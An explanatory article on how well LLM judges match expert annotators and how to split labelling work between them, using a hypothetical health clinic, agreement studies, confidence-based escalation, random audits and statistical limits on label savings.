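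Outcomes arrive slowly and can be misleading. A patient may ignore bad advice or have a complication after good advice, and the clinic never learns what would have happened after an answer it blocked. Dawes points out a similar problem in graduate admissions, where a student's success may seem to confirm the committee's judgment when much of the credit belongs to the programme. He recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per cue even for fitting a simple equation to outcomes. The clinic would probably record too few harms to train a language model on, but it could still use them to test one.

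The clinic can also test the judge when new guidance shows that the physicians were wrong about a drug. The physicians relabel the old answers, and the clinic runs the judge on them again. If the judge still passes the dangerous answers, it has probably copied the physicians' mistake or never had the relevant information. The physicians should relabel the answers without knowing what happened to each patient, since a bad outcome can make reasonable advice look careless.

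The clinic doesn't have to wait for new guidance if better-informed experts are available. It could give an anaesthetist and a pharmacist a sample of the answers, along with the patients' charts and enough time to check the literature. For each kind of answer, the average difference between their labels and the original ones estimates how far off the original panel was. Adding the corrected labels to the training set would also give the judge examples where copying the original panel gives the wrong label.

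Goldberg's "true" diagnoses were expert judgments of this sort, since clinicians made them with more information than a test profile. Better-informed experts can also share mistakes, and a model trained on their labels may learn to repeat those mistakes instead of the original panel's. The clinic would still benefit if the better-informed experts were wrong less often than the panel.

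## How closely annotator models have matched experts

Most published studies test whether a judge gives the same labels as a panel of experts. That is easier than testing whether the judge is right, which is the purpose of bringing in better-informed experts. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to not much better than chance, depending on the design of the comparison as well as on the model.

### GDPval's trained grader

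OpenAI trained GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, to compare two pieces of finished work the way a professional in the field would. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the grader full credit when it reached the same verdict as an expert, half credit when only one of them called a tie, and none when they preferred opposite pieces. By this measure, it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between experts.

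The five-point gap may matter more than its size suggests, because a grader can score well above zero without reading any of the work. Calling every comparison a tie would earn at least 50%. Experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, so a grader that always picked the human's work would score at least 52.4% on that model and more on weaker ones. The paper says that statistics such as kappa are less suitable here because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores. Without a correction for chance, it's hard to tell how much skill the 66% reflects.

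The figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks. The grader often couldn't grade those reliably because it has no internet access, can run only Python code and processes sounds other than speech poorly. On the rest, both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so agreement will probably fall as models improve. The grader already does worse on strong OpenAI models. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

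### HealthBench's prompted grader

HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, which is given a prompt but not trained on physicians' labels. In OpenAI's original test, its macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. The grader therefore matches a physician about as well as another physician does, though agreement is not high in either case.

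The replication used HealthBench's physician labels, so it confirms the original result but doesn't show whether it holds for new material. Agnoli and colleagues then used the grader to check Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against 41,180 criteria. Their coders had no clinical training, so the team relied on the earlier validation of the grader. That is reasonable if the grader handles search summaries as well as chatbot replies, but nobody has tested whether it does.

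An overall score is also a poor measure of accuracy on rare subjects. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental-health conversations in HealthBench, of which only three (0.9%) were about psychosis. The grader could get all three wrong without visibly changing its macro-F1.

### The Rwandan study

Williams and colleagues found much weaker agreement in Rwanda, even though some of their AI judges were newer than GPT-4.1. They used 524 questions from community health workers, each answered by several models and a local clinician. Six Rwandan clinicians and five AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The AI judges received the rubric and four scored examples in a prompt, with no additional training.

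A model judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

Even four matches may overstate how well Claude could replace a clinician, because the test compares average scores. A judge can pass by scoring some answers too high and others too low. On individual answers, agreement (weighted kappa) averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two models. Because the models agreed with each other far more than with the clinicians, a second AI judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

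Combining the judges helped a little. The best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it would probably do worse on new answers. No judge or combination matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The clinicians found some biased answers, while the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score on that criterion.

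The most expensive judge cost 1/75 as much as a clinician. The clinic would save less than that if its physicians still had to score the other seven criteria, because they would have to read every answer.

Some of the disagreement may be due to the clinicians, who tended to rate answers by fellow clinicians more highly than answers by models. The study has no independent measure of which answers were better. The rubric probably matters too. HealthBench graders judge whether a reply includes a particular piece of advice, while graders using the Rwandan rubric rate how well an answer fits medical consensus on a scale of 1 to 5. Williams and colleagues suggest that a prompt with local guidelines and more examples might reduce the disagreement.

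### Responses to people in mental distress

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, tested LLM judges on replies to messages that a person with psychosis might send. They based the messages on 16 published case descriptions and collected replies from four models. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped them write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion.

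Two people then labelled all 64 replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three prompted judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against this consensus. The best judge matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion.

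Neither of the two people had clinical training, so the kappas measure how well a model matches lay readers who apply criteria that clinicians helped write. Clinicians might apply the criteria differently. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses disagreed most on psychosis, suicide and self-harm. Reese and colleagues plan to use clinically trained raters next.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, used raters with psychiatric training. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations with ten responses each, one from a human and nine from models. The raters and four LLMs prompted as judges scored every response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, producing 70,000 expert scores and a similar number from each LLM.

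The judges gave higher average scores than the experts in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality. The gap was widest for empathy, where the experts averaged about 4.0 and the judges averaged 0.58 to 0.82 points higher.

A developer can correct a judge that always scores 0.7 points too high by subtracting 0.7, but a judge that ranks responses differently from experts is harder to correct. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores across all the conversations and tested whether judges and experts ranked the nine models alike. The ICC for consistency was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, but only 0.26 to 0.69 for safety.

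The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. That left little difference for the judges to detect, so the safety result doesn't prove that they miss danger. The good results also need caution, because averaging over 1,000 conversations hides mistakes about individual responses. The judges' empathy scores for those typically differed from the experts' by more than a point. These judges might help the clinic choose between two chatbots, but the results don't show that they can decide whether one reply is safe to send.

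### Why a judge can seem to beat the experts

Some studies report that a judge agrees with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. This can happen even when the judge is no more accurate than any of the experts.

Suppose three experts and a judge label yes-or-no cases. Each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

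0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The majority is right when at least two of the three experts are right:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

The judge agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 0.807

The judge agrees with the experts' majority label 81% of the time, while the experts agree with one another 74.5% of the time, although all four are equally accurate. The judge scores higher because voting has removed some of the experts' mistakes from the reference, and a fourth expert would also have scored 81%. Comparing each expert with the majority of all three would unfairly favor the experts, who would score 87% because each helped to decide the majority.

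Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, reports a much larger gap. The study tested how well models answer questions about patients' health records, using a small prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark the answers correct or incorrect. Three physicians marked 79 of the same answers. GPT-4o-mini's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.911, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.566.

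The same kind of calculation gives a rough idea of how a fourth physician would have done. If half the answers are correct and the physicians' mistakes are independent, a kappa of 0.566 between physicians means that each is right about 88% of the time. Their majority is then right about 96% of the time, and a fourth physician's kappa with it would be:

(2 × 0.876 − 1) × (2 × 0.958 − 1) = 0.69

Voting would therefore explain about a third of the gap. The judge still seems to have matched the majority better than another physician would have, although 79 answers is a small sample.

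In an earlier check in the same study, the judge's agreement with physicians depended heavily on how strictly they graded. One physician accepted answers that got the main point right, and another required complete agreement with the reference answer. On 100 answers, the judge's kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one. The judge accepted 14% of the answers, the strict physician 13% and the lenient physician 26%. Basu had chosen the strict standard in advance, which makes sense for a study of model failures. Someone who wanted to credit useful partial answers would need a different judge.

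A model can still score low when it is compared with a majority of experts. Basu also had models label how many reasoning steps each of 50 questions required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.916 with the physicians' majority, while GPT-4o had 0.311. Forum AI's 86% for NewsBench is also agreement with a consensus, so it can't be compared with a figure for agreement between two experts.

It's fairer to compare the judge with one expert at a time. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* did this for a model that identified signs and symptoms in hospital admission notes. The model's kappa with a physician was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two physicians. It found 69.7% of the signs and symptoms the physician had marked. Its accuracy of 99.3% means little, because most of the 404 possible labels don't apply to a typical note.

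*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored both the judge and the physicians against a majority. Each physician was compared with the other two, and a fourth settled any disagreement between those two. The physicians' average macro-F1 was 0.904, and the judge's macro-F1 against the majority of three was 0.930. The apparent superiority of model judges in other studies would probably shrink in a comparison like this.

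### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this idea into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people label the same cases. The developer sets one person aside and compares both that person's labels and the LLM judge's with those of the remaining people. On each case, whichever is closer to the remaining people wins, and both win if they are equally close. The developer repeats this for each person. Each comparison therefore uses the same reference labels for the judge and the person, and includes neither's own labels in that reference.

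The test subtracts an allowance from each human's win rate, because a model is cheaper and faster, and then checks whether the judge's win rate is reliably above the result. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore succeed against a human who wins more often, and it passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

In the example with three experts, the judge and each expert would win equally often, so the judge would pass with enough cases. But an allowance of 0.2 is generous for yes-or-no labels. A judge that was right only 60% of the time would also pass with enough cases, because it would trail each expert by 17.5 percentage points. If the clinic used the test to decide whether a model could screen for dangerous answers, its physicians would want a much smaller allowance.

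Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace people, depending partly on the prompt. The original version requires the same people to label every case, which is difficult when physicians work different shifts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each case, swaps one for the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 cases were often enough. Models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

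### Predictive coding in legal review

Lawyers had a similar problem long before chatbots, because each side in a large lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for the ones it must hand over. In predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software trained on those labels sorts or ranks the rest.

In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) used documents that lawyers had reviewed when Verizon bought the telephone company MCI. Two new teams of reviewers labelled 5,000 of them and matched the original decisions about 76% and 72% of the time. Two computer systems matched them about 83% of the time. Most of the documents were irrelevant, so raw agreement makes both the people and the software look more accurate than they were.

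Grossman and Cormack (2011) had better evidence, from a public competition in which senior lawyers settled disputed labels. Reviews that combined people and software found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people reviewing the whole collection found 59%. But Grossman and Cormack had picked the most successful software-assisted entries, some of which Cormack's own university had submitted.

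An American judge approved predictive coding in 2012, and by 2015 the same judge considered its acceptance settled law. Law firms now use it routinely, and some newer products replace the training sample with written instructions to a large language model. In each new case, lawyers still draw random samples from the documents the software set aside and count the relevant ones it missed, because software that worked well on one company's emails may not work on another's.

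### Automated essay scoring

Researchers began scoring essays by computer in the 1960s. The testing company ETS introduced its e-rater software on a business-school admissions test in 1999. Developers fit e-rater to human raters' scores, using measurable features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation.

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared software and human scores on essays from two ETS tests. Overall, the software matched a human rater about as well as a second human did. However, it tended to score test-takers from mainland China noticeably higher than people did, and African American test-takers noticeably lower.

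An overall figure can easily hide such a gap. If software scores a group half a point too low and the group makes up 5% of test-takers, the average for everyone falls by only 0.025 points. The clinic's judge could make the same kind of error on replies to patients who write in broken English, and the clinic would notice only if it measured agreement for those patients separately.

A later ETS study suggested that the scores differed partly because human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features, much like the equations psychologists once fitted to expert judgments. On its graduate admissions test, ETS limited the effect by using e-rater to check a human's score and bringing in a second human when the two scores differed too much. Some testing programmes now rely more heavily on software. In 2024, Texas began using it to score most written answers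 on its state school tests, and human scorers handled about a quarter.

### What the successful judges share

The strongest results come from narrow questions with explicit answers. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients put pressure on a model, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether it had given in. Kappa was 0.957 and 0.936 between the panel and each of two clinicians, and 0.936 between the clinicians themselves. At Mayo, where physicians had defined each category in advance, Collaco and colleagues report a kappa of 0.852 between the prompted judge and the physicians' settled verdicts.

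The table shows results from six of the studies. The figures are kappas except where marked.

| Task | Model | Reference | Model with reference | Raters with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | Trained | Individual experts | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% agreement |
| Health replies, specific criteria | Prompted | Individual physicians | Macro-F1 0.707 | Macro-F1 0.681 |
| Rwandan health advice, 1–5 scale | Prompted | Individual clinicians | 0.22 | 0.32 |
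| Replies to psychosis | Prompted | Consensus of two lay raters | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Answers about health records | Prompted | Majority of three physicians | 0.911 | 0.566 |
| Giving in to emergency patients | Prompted | Individual clinicians | 0.936 to 0.957 | 0.936 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google compared broad and narrow questions more directly. They replaced general principles for judging personal health advice with more than 100 yes-or-no checks, and an AI model picked the relevant ones for each question. Agreement with a separate panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. Some of the gain probably comes from asking easier questions, since experts also agree more when they only check whether something is present. The checks are useful only if they cover what makes advice good.

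Agreement between humans doesn't fully predict a model judge's performance, though. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, a model judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist on accuracy with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.66 between the ophthalmologist and a trainee. On completeness, the judge's kappa was 0.44 and the trainee's was 0.57. To judge completeness, a model has to work out what a good answer would have included, which a prompt may not supply.

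Most of the judges that came close to experts were only prompted, not trained on expert labels. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a prompted reasoning model reached an ICC of 0.818 with human raters of clinical summaries and did better than models trained on the task. Training can still help a smaller model. The Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested judges on 82,500 held-out decisions. The developers' own trained judge had an average macro-F1 of 0.826, compared with 0.777 for an untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 0.759 for GPT-5.1 with strict instructions. The developers' judge was built for one kind of material, as was AutoEval, Google's judge of sleep and fitness advice.

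Good overall agreement can also hide a label that the judge never uses. The clinicians in *SycoEval-EM* labeled 5% and 11% of the conversations as ones where the model avoided the issue. The panel of judges never used that label, just as the judges in Rwanda almost never reported demographic bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. A clinic should also check each category that matters, especially the rare ones.

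### New models, languages and places

Newer judge models don't always agree more closely with experts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared recent models with clinicians on 50 responses. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter clinician and approved 17 responses that the clinician rejected. A Grok model reached 0.55. Requiring all four judges to approve a response gave 0.56. The sample is too small to rank these options with confidence.

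Agreement can also depend on which chatbot wrote the answers. Physicians may find one model's answers harder to grade than another's. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians had low agreement on about 6% of cases for some models and 28% for others. Many validations don't account for this because they test a judge on a single model's answers. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between its judge and trained annotators, but it used answers from only one model and cautions against assuming the same result for others.

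That judge did about as well in Chinese as in English, with agreement of about 95% and 96% on the same number of items. Both languages are common in training data, so this was a fairly easy test. In the Rwandan study, the gap between MedGemma's average scores and the clinicians' was 0.24 points wider in Kinyarwanda than in English, and GPT-5's gap was 0.12 points wider. Claude's gap changed by only 0.05 points, and that of an openly available OpenAI model was 0.13 points narrower. The two languages had different questions, which may account for some of these changes.

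There is less evidence about whether a judge that matches experts in one place will match them in another. HealthBench and the Rwandan study got very different results, but they used different models, rubrics and physicians, so location may not explain the difference. A cleaner test would have one judge grade a set of answers with one rubric, then compare its verdicts with those of physicians in two countries.

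If the clinic starts serving patients in Spanish, its physicians will need to label some Spanish answers before relying on the old agreement figure. A random sample of 100 cases, which is often enough for *AltRA-Test*, may be enough to compare the judge with the physicians overall, but it would contain too few dangerous answers to show whether the judge catches them.

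## Dividing the work between the model and the experts

A model that agrees with the physicians 85% of the time will disagree with them on about 1,500 of the clinic's 10,000 answers a month. The physicians can't read all 10,000 to find these, but they can read the answers on which the model's confidence is low, where they will find the most mistakes per hour. They also need to read a random sample, because the model makes some of its mistakes with high confidence.

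### Setting a threshold for escalation

The usual way to escalate is by confidence. The model gives each label a confidence score, such as the probability of "pass", and the clinic picks a threshold. The model labels the answers that score above the threshold, and physicians label the rest.

A model's confidence is often wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4 and two weaker models which of two responses people would prefer. All three were overconfident, whether the researchers used the models' internal probabilities or asked them how sure they were. The researchers therefore used human labels to set the confidence threshold.

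Under their procedure, the clinic's physicians would first choose the highest error rate they will accept among the model's labels, say 10%, and the chance they will accept of exceeding it, say one in ten. They then label 500 randomly chosen answers, called the calibration set. Software starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model disagrees with the physicians on answers above it. Because the model can do well on a small sample by luck, the software also calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit passes 10%.

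Suppose 300 of the 500 answers are above a threshold, and the model disagrees with the physicians on 20 of them. The disagreement rate is 6.7% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. The next lower threshold adds 50 answers and 10 disagreements. The rate is now 8.6%, still below the target, but the upper limit is nearly 11%, so the software keeps the earlier threshold. The model would then label about 6,000 of the month's answers and leave 4,000 for the physicians.

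The procedure comes with a guarantee:

P(model agrees with the experts, given that its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate, 10%. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the one-in-ten chance that the calibration set was misleadingly easy.

The guarantee works with any measure of confidence, but with a poor one, too many cases go to the experts. Jung and colleagues improved theirs by running the model several times, each time with a few examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. When the examples were given random labels, the gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

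The test ran the full procedure 1,000 times on each of two datasets, with a new random split each time. A cheap model went first, and a stronger one took over if the cheap model's confidence was too low. The targets were 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries labelled | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers labelled | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
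| GPT-4 labels everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold, but no upper limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without the upper limit (middle row), the threshold looked good enough on the calibration set but failed about half the time on new cases.

The procedure left 37 to 44% of the cases unlabelled, even though the targets were modest and the labels were preferences about everyday text. In an expert-in-the-loop system, specialists would have to label those cases, and they would probably disagree about many of them. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per case. On average, 82% of people chose the majority answer on the cases the models had left unlabelled, compared with 90% on the others. The clinic might want two physicians for each escalated answer, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

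### What can break the guarantee

The mathematics assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are random draws from the same population. That assumption fails if patients start asking about a new drug, or if the clinic chooses calibration cases by active learning. Jung and colleagues broke the assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it labelled slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging for a clinic that replaces its chatbot, but a change in what patients ask about is probably a bigger shift.

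The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all answers above the threshold. At the clinic it would allow up to 600 errors among 6,000 answers, and all 600 could be dangerous answers that the model passed. Wrongly failing a good answer does less harm, so the physicians could calibrate separately on the answers the model passes and accept a lower error rate there. This would require more labels.

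### Learning where the expert is weak

A confidence threshold accounts for the model's weaknesses but not the expert's. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about an answer on anaesthesia, and the surgeon on duty is right about such answers only 60% of the time. A threshold of 80% would send the answer to the surgeon and make a mistake more likely.

Learning to defer trains the model together with the rule for handing cases to the expert, using data on when the expert is right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested the idea on pictures from 100 categories. The simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the categories it knew and guessed on the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, learning to defer beat a method based on confidence scores by 1.6 percentage points on average. Outside that range, the two methods did about equally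 well.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends the method to choose both the expert and the information the expert receives, taking into account the cost of each. At the clinic, such a system could learn to send a question about aspirin to a cardiologist along with the patient's chart, and a question about fasting to whoever is available.

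But the developers need to know when the expert is wrong. The simulated expert's mistakes were easy to count because every picture had a known category. The clinic can't use its own labels to find mistakes that its physicians share, so it would need outcomes or better-informed specialists. Without any training, most clinics could get much of the benefit by following a simple rule, such as sending every question about anaesthesia to an anaesthetist.

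### Why confident mistakes need a random audit

Suppose the hospital changes its fasting advice, and the model keeps passing answers that give the old rule. The old rule was correct when the physicians labelled the training answers, so the model is nearly certain about these answers, and the escalation rule sends none of them to a physician. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because the model is more confident about these mistakes than about many of its correct labels.

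In a random audit, every answer has the same chance of selection, however confident the model is. An audit of 300 of the 10,000 answers would include about two of the 60 on average. It would have a 16% chance of including none, but if the problem continued for a second month, the chance of missing it in both audits would be under 3%. The physicians should label the audited answers without seeing the model's labels, because pre-filled labels strongly affect people's choices. If they already label every escalated answer, they can draw the audit from the rest.

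### Correcting the model's average

The audit also lets the clinic estimate how good its chatbot is. Suppose the model passes 82% of the 10,000 answers. On the 300 audited answers, the model passes 80% and the physicians pass 74%, and the two disagree on about 15%.

The clinic could report the model's 82%, which uses every answer but includes the model's leniency. It could also report the physicians' 74%, which has no such bias but is based on only 300 answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their estimate of an average, which survey statisticians had long known as the difference estimator, is:

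corrected rate = model's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − model's rate on the audit sample)

For the clinic, this gives 0.82 + (0.74 − 0.80) = 0.76. The model's pass rate on the audited answers was six points too high, so the clinic subtracts six points from 82%. Starting with the physicians' 74% and adding two points gives the same result. The model passed a smaller share of the audited answers than of the rest, which suggests that the audited answers happened to be slightly worse.

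To see how much the model helped, compare the sampling variance of the two estimates. The difference between the physicians' label and the model's is 1 or −1 on 15% of the audited answers and 0 on the others, with an average of −0.06. Its variance is 0.15 − 0.06², or about 0.146. The model's own labels have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore:

0.146 / 300 + 0.148 / 10,000 = 0.00050

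With the physicians' labels alone, the variance would be 0.74 × 0.26 / 300 = 0.00064, about 1.28 times as large. Adding the model's 10,000 labels to the physicians' 300 therefore gives the same precision as about 380 physicians' labels alone, a saving of about 80, and reduces the 95% margin of error from 5.0 points to 4.4.

The clinic can do better by trusting the model less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, λ, which can be rearranged as:

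corrected rate = experts' rate on the audit sample + λ × (model's rate on all cases − model's rate on the audit sample)

When λ is 1, this is the formula above, and when λ is 0, it ignores the model. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the experts'. Here it is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of about 75%, as precise as one from about 450 expert labels alone, rather than 300. A λ of 1 is too high because the model's labels are only a rough guide to whether the audited answers were worse than usual. With a poor model, a λ of 1 can even make the estimate less precise than using the experts' labels alone, but the best λ never does.

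Neither version assumes that the model is accurate, but the experts must label a random sample of the same cases. The model also can't have trained on the audited labels, or it would seem more accurate on the audited cases than it is on others. The audit labels must come from experts, not from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 reference cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. If an audit used such labels, the corrected rate would still contain errors from the model that supplied them.

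The correction applies only to the chatbot the experts audited. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's errors may differ between the models being compared, so a clinic choosing between two chatbots should have experts audit both.

### Why a judge can't do much better than double the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in an important set of cases the saving can never exceed two times, so a saving of 1.5 times is better than it may seem when the model's labels are almost free.

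Their main result is that combining expert labels with the judge's verdicts is at most as good as doubling the number of expert labels, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies. This assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a right-or-wrong verdict, and that experts label a random sample. The estimate must be unbiased and can use the verdicts but not the content of the answers. The judge must also match the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a right answer.

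No method can achieve more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

For example, suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The 800 unflagged answers are then certainly right, but a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Before the judge's verdicts, the variance was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, only the flagged fifth is uncertain, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the ratio is 1.8. If some of the judge's 100 mistakes are missed wrong answers, the ratio is lower.

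If the judge is as accurate as the chatbot, the best case is twice the chatbot's success rate, so it approaches two as the chatbot improves but never reaches it. If the judge is only 85% accurate and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the best case is 1.5.

The limit doesn't strictly apply to the clinic, whose judge agrees with the physicians on 85% of answers while the chatbot passes only 74%. For judges that make fewer mistakes than the chatbot, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit, about 3.5 here, which is far above the clinic's actual figure of 1.5. In their experiments, the factor was usually below two, even when a strong model judged a somewhat weaker one. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The models are now old, but the proof doesn't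 depend on which models are used.

A judge model that often agrees with the experts doesn't necessarily save any expert labels. For example, if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the experts 95% of the time but saves no labels.

Without expert labels, a weak judge can rank strong models in the wrong order. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and both get right everything the judge would get right. Whenever either model gets another question right, its answer differs from the judge's, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this. The order of the ten best models changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a test of general knowledge, supplied the answer key.

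For developers of new models, this means that a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels they need, unless judging is easier than answering. Judging is often easier. A physician who wrote a checklist may have already done the difficult part, and checking whether an answer mentions blood thinners is easier than advising a patient about them. Dorner and colleagues also exempt tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge, the kind of judge that expert-in-the-loop developers hope to build. The theorem covers only the number of labels needed to measure an average, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for finding bad answers.

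### Where the saved hours go

At two minutes per answer, the clinic's physicians would need about 333 hours a month to read all 10,000 answers. Reading the 4,000 escalated ones takes 133 hours, and the audit takes another ten. The model saves 190 hours only in comparison with reading every answer, which the clinic was never going to pay for. If its physicians had previously checked a few dozen answers a month, the new system gives them far more labelling to do.

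Goldfarb's argument for Forum AI was that experts would put the time they saved into benchmarks and discussions with engineers. Studies of annotator models tend to report the cost of a label or its agreement with experts, not how the experts used the time they saved. Forum AI sends its hardest cases to its expert panel and leadership team, but its post on the process doesn't give the number of cases or the hours spent on them.

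The limited evidence available suggests that the experts' part is easy to postpone. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for choosing an AI judge for a dental hygiene coach. It first compares candidate judges with each other, so that experts spend time only on the most promising ones. The researchers ran all the automated stages with five judges, but no dental hygiene expert has graded the responses yet. They acknowledge this and call the findings preliminary.

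Benchmarks need experts for more than one round of labelling. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to evaluate models on business decisions, reports that adding newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original evaluators. New evaluators would give different scores, so a fair comparison could require repeating the whole study. Cheaper labels don't solve that problem unless the developer also keeps paying the experts to come back. The clinic could first reserve physicians' hours for revising the rubric, then set the threshold for escalating answers to fit the hours that remain.

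### Whether experts lose skill

Experts who leave routine cases to a model also get less practice. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Finding adenomas early prevents some cancers.

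In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

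The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the total number of colonoscopies with and without AI rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

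In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when software reliably does one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant only to generate a hypothesis.

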